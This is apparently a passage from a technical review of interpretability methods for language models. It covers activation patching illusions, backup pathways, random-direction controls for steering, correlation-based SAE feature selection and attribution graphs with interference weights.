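The direction halfway between a and b correlates perfectly with topic. Patching that direction from a medical prompt into another prompt changes the activations along a and b from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the model adds a disclaimer. The researcher would conclude that the direction carries the effect of topic, even though the model doesn't normally use it that way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research that found illusions of this kind.

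### Backup pathways

Ablation can miss a cause if other components compensate for its removal. In the earlier Llama-3.1-8B example, zeroing any one of six neurons did almost nothing because the others made up for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as a general problem, known as the hydra effect, and argues that interventions tend to reveal several sufficient causes instead of one simple mechanism.

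Removing several features at once can reveal effects that don't appear when each is removed alone. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features in Qwen3-1.7B, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left the model's recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. When they suppressed all three, the model kept the sentence structure but replaced much of the content with placeholders.

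Suppressing all three also pushes the activations nearly twice as far as suppressing one at the same strength, so the size of the push could explain the damage. To test this, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed the activations about as far in 50 random directions. A strict check found placeholders in 7 of 72 answers with all three features suppressed, but in only 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The size of the push alone is therefore unlikely to explain the damage, though the 72 answers come from only six prompts and so are not independent.

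### Random directions as a null model

Almost any large enough change to a model's activations will change its output. To find out whether an effect is specific to a feature, researchers compare it with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction.

In some experiments, random directions have little effect. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction that controls whether a model declines to answer, while random directions had no clear systematic effect, although that comparison used only one run.

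In other experiments, random directions have noticeable effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model towards or away from social events in stories. At the two highest strengths, a random direction reduced social events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The chosen direction had much larger effects. It raised social events by 24 and 34 points relative to the random direction, and lowered them by 18 and 25 points when reversed. The study used only one random direction, so it could not measure how much the effect varies between random directions.

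*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that random directions also pushed some larger Qwen models from Chinese towards English. It recommends comparing a steering effect with the model's sensitivity to random changes, instead of assuming that they do nothing.

A null model can keep properties other than the size of the push. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used three null models for steering directions calculated from examples with and without a behaviour. One kept the size of the push. Another shuffled the examples' labels before calculating the direction. The third matched how much the steering disturbed the model's answers to unrelated prompts, which makes it the best control for general damage. The real directions had an average effect of 0.124, while the averages for all three null models were close to zero.

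A direction that has a clearly larger effect than a random one may still not be specific to the task. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the direction for a task in Qwen had a normalised effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random direction. Three other meaningful directions of the same size had effects of 0.61 to 0.67 on the same task. In Llama, the chosen direction had an effect of 0.82, and none of the four alternatives exceeded 0.09.

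The right control for the disclaimer example depends on the claim. A random direction tests whether any push of that size would produce disclaimers. To test whether this feature matters more than other medical features, the researcher should compare it with features that are active on the same medical prompts at similar rates and strengths.

### Do features chosen by correlation change behaviour?

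Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, tested this directly. They correlated SAE features with whether a model gave the desired answer, took the feature with the strongest positive correlation in each layer, and amplified it. In one version of the method, they kept only the features that improved the results. These are the numbers they kept in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test | What it measures | Features kept |
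|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 27 of 31 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 24 of 31 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Social bias | 17 of 31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | 14 of 31 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder general knowledge | 5 of 31 |

If amplifying a feature only changed the results at random, up to half of the features would still pass. The shares that passed on HarmBench and MMLU are well above that, while the share on BBQ is about what chance could produce. On MMLU-Pro, most of the features that correlated with correct answers did not improve the results. Correlation was therefore a useful guide for only some behaviours.

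Cho and colleagues raised Gemma 2 2B's MMLU score from 52.2 to 55.5 per cent by amplifying one feature per layer, chosen by correlation. When they chose features at random instead, the score fell to 6.3 per cent. Guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, so the random features probably stopped the model from answering in the required format, although Cho and colleagues describe the result as comparable to chance. Features chosen by correlation therefore do much less damage than random ones, but the random control is too destructive to show whether the three-point gain is specific to the correlated features.

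The refusal results show why specificity matters. In one run on Gemma, steering raised refusals of harmful requests from 46 to 60 per cent, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones from 2 to 22 per cent. The features made the model refuse more often in general without making it better at recognising harm. At twice the strength, refusals of harmful requests fell to 7.5 per cent as the model broke down.

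Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, also found that features chosen by statistical scores can steer a model. In Llama 2 7B, the features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples raised the success rate for steering sentiment from 38 to 60 per cent.

The ranking was not a precise guide, though. Liu and colleagues made 32 new sets by replacing the lower half of the top 100 features with a random selection from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets worked better than the original, but with 32 attempts a few probably would by luck, so this is only weak evidence that the ranking misses good features. Replacing some of the features with others that had similar directions also raised the success rate, from 60 to 63 per cent.

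A feature can be a good detector without having a useful effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave SAE features from Gemma 2 an input score and an output score. The input score measures how well the words that activate a feature match the words its direction should promote. The output score measures whether amplifying the feature promotes those words. Few features scored highly on both. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in later ones.

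One early feature was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". In the disclaimer example, a feature that detects medical words and one that promotes "consult your doctor" could both correlate with disclaimers, but amplifying them would have different effects.

Arad and colleagues report that removing features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective, but that figure compares their results with scores from an earlier benchmark. Compared with their own unfiltered features, the steering score rose by a factor of 1.9 in one layer (from 0.29 to 0.55) and 1.2 in another (from 0.39 to 0.47). Prompting the model scored about 1.07, so it still controlled the output much better than steering did.

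The evidence is weaker for more abstract behaviours. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the top 100 features that were much more active in step-by-step reasoning than in ordinary text, for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. Inserting a few words associated with the feature into ordinary text was enough to raise its activation significantly in 45 to 90 per cent of cases.

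They then used another language model to examine 248 of the remaining features. The model wrote ordinary text that activated the features, and it paraphrased reasoning so that the features stayed inactive. None of the 248 met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature.

This is good evidence that many of the features respond to phrases such as "Let's break down". The result of zero is harder to interpret, because the test let the language model search for counterexamples for up to ten rounds. Without a known reasoning feature to try the test on, we cannot tell whether even a genuine one would pass.

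Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the features in Gemma 3 12B. Amplifying them did not improve accuracy on either of two difficult tests. On one, GPQA, accuracy fell from 38 per cent to 14, 20 or 33 per cent, depending on the feature. The two lowest scores are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so amplifying the features may simply have damaged the model. The falls therefore do not show that the features play a role in reasoning.

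### How attribution graphs use co-activation

Features that activate together may not be linked in the network. Links inferred from the weights can also play no useful part in the network's behaviour, and researchers use co-activation to discount these.

The virtual weight between two features is the inner product of the earlier feature's output direction and the later feature's input direction. It determines how strongly the earlier feature can affect the later one through the residual stream. Because of superposition, unrelated features can have large virtual weights. Researchers call these interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

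Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced attribution graphs, which describe how a model processes a single prompt. An attribution graph multiplies each virtual weight by the activation of the earlier feature, and includes only features that are active on that prompt. A large weight between two features that are never active together therefore never appears. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) state in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs.

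To describe a network across all prompts, the researchers need an average. One that they have used is target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA(i → j) = Vᵢⱼ · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here Vᵢⱼ is the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations, and E is the average over tokens. For on/off features, the fraction is how often the earlier feature is active when the later one is. The fraction is zero if the two features are never active together.

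TWERA does not control for shared causes. For the two features in the earlier code example, it multiplies the virtual weight by 0.14, instead of the 0.029 it would use if the features were independent. An interference weight between features that share a topic could therefore still look important.

Discounting by co-activation also hides inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, TWERA is zero, however strong the connection. *Circuit Tracing* gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for well-known people and things suppress features for being unable to answer. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented name, Michael Batkin.

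A later study, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tested which weights matter. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, then rewrote it as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest weight from the token "IN" to an output promoted "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affected the output, it made the prediction worse.

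They measured each weight's effectiveness, which estimates how much removing it would change the model's predictions:

effectiveness = ½ E[ Var_p(a) ]

where a lists how much the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and the variance uses the model's probabilities p. Suppose a weight adds 2 to the score of a single token. Its effectiveness is 0.42 if that token has a probability of 30 per cent, but only 0.002 if the probability is 0.1 per cent. A large weight towards an implausible token therefore counts for little. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

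Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the weights increased the model's loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 per cent increased it by 0.1. The researchers also measured helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when a weight is removed. The most effective weights were mostly helpful, but some were harmful. For example, some fairly effective weights of a feature active on the ends of French words made predictions worse.

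In the study, effectiveness gave results quite similar to TWERA's, which suggests that co-activation is a reasonable shortcut for finding weights that affect the output. But the model was very small, and neither measure can replace testing whether a weight helps, which takes more compute.

*Circuit Tracing* treats attribution graphs as hypotheses to check with interventions, partly because they describe a simplified replacement for the model. In one check, the researchers removed features from the original model and measured how much other features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. The graphs are therefore a good guide to which features affect each other, but an individual arrow could still be wrong.
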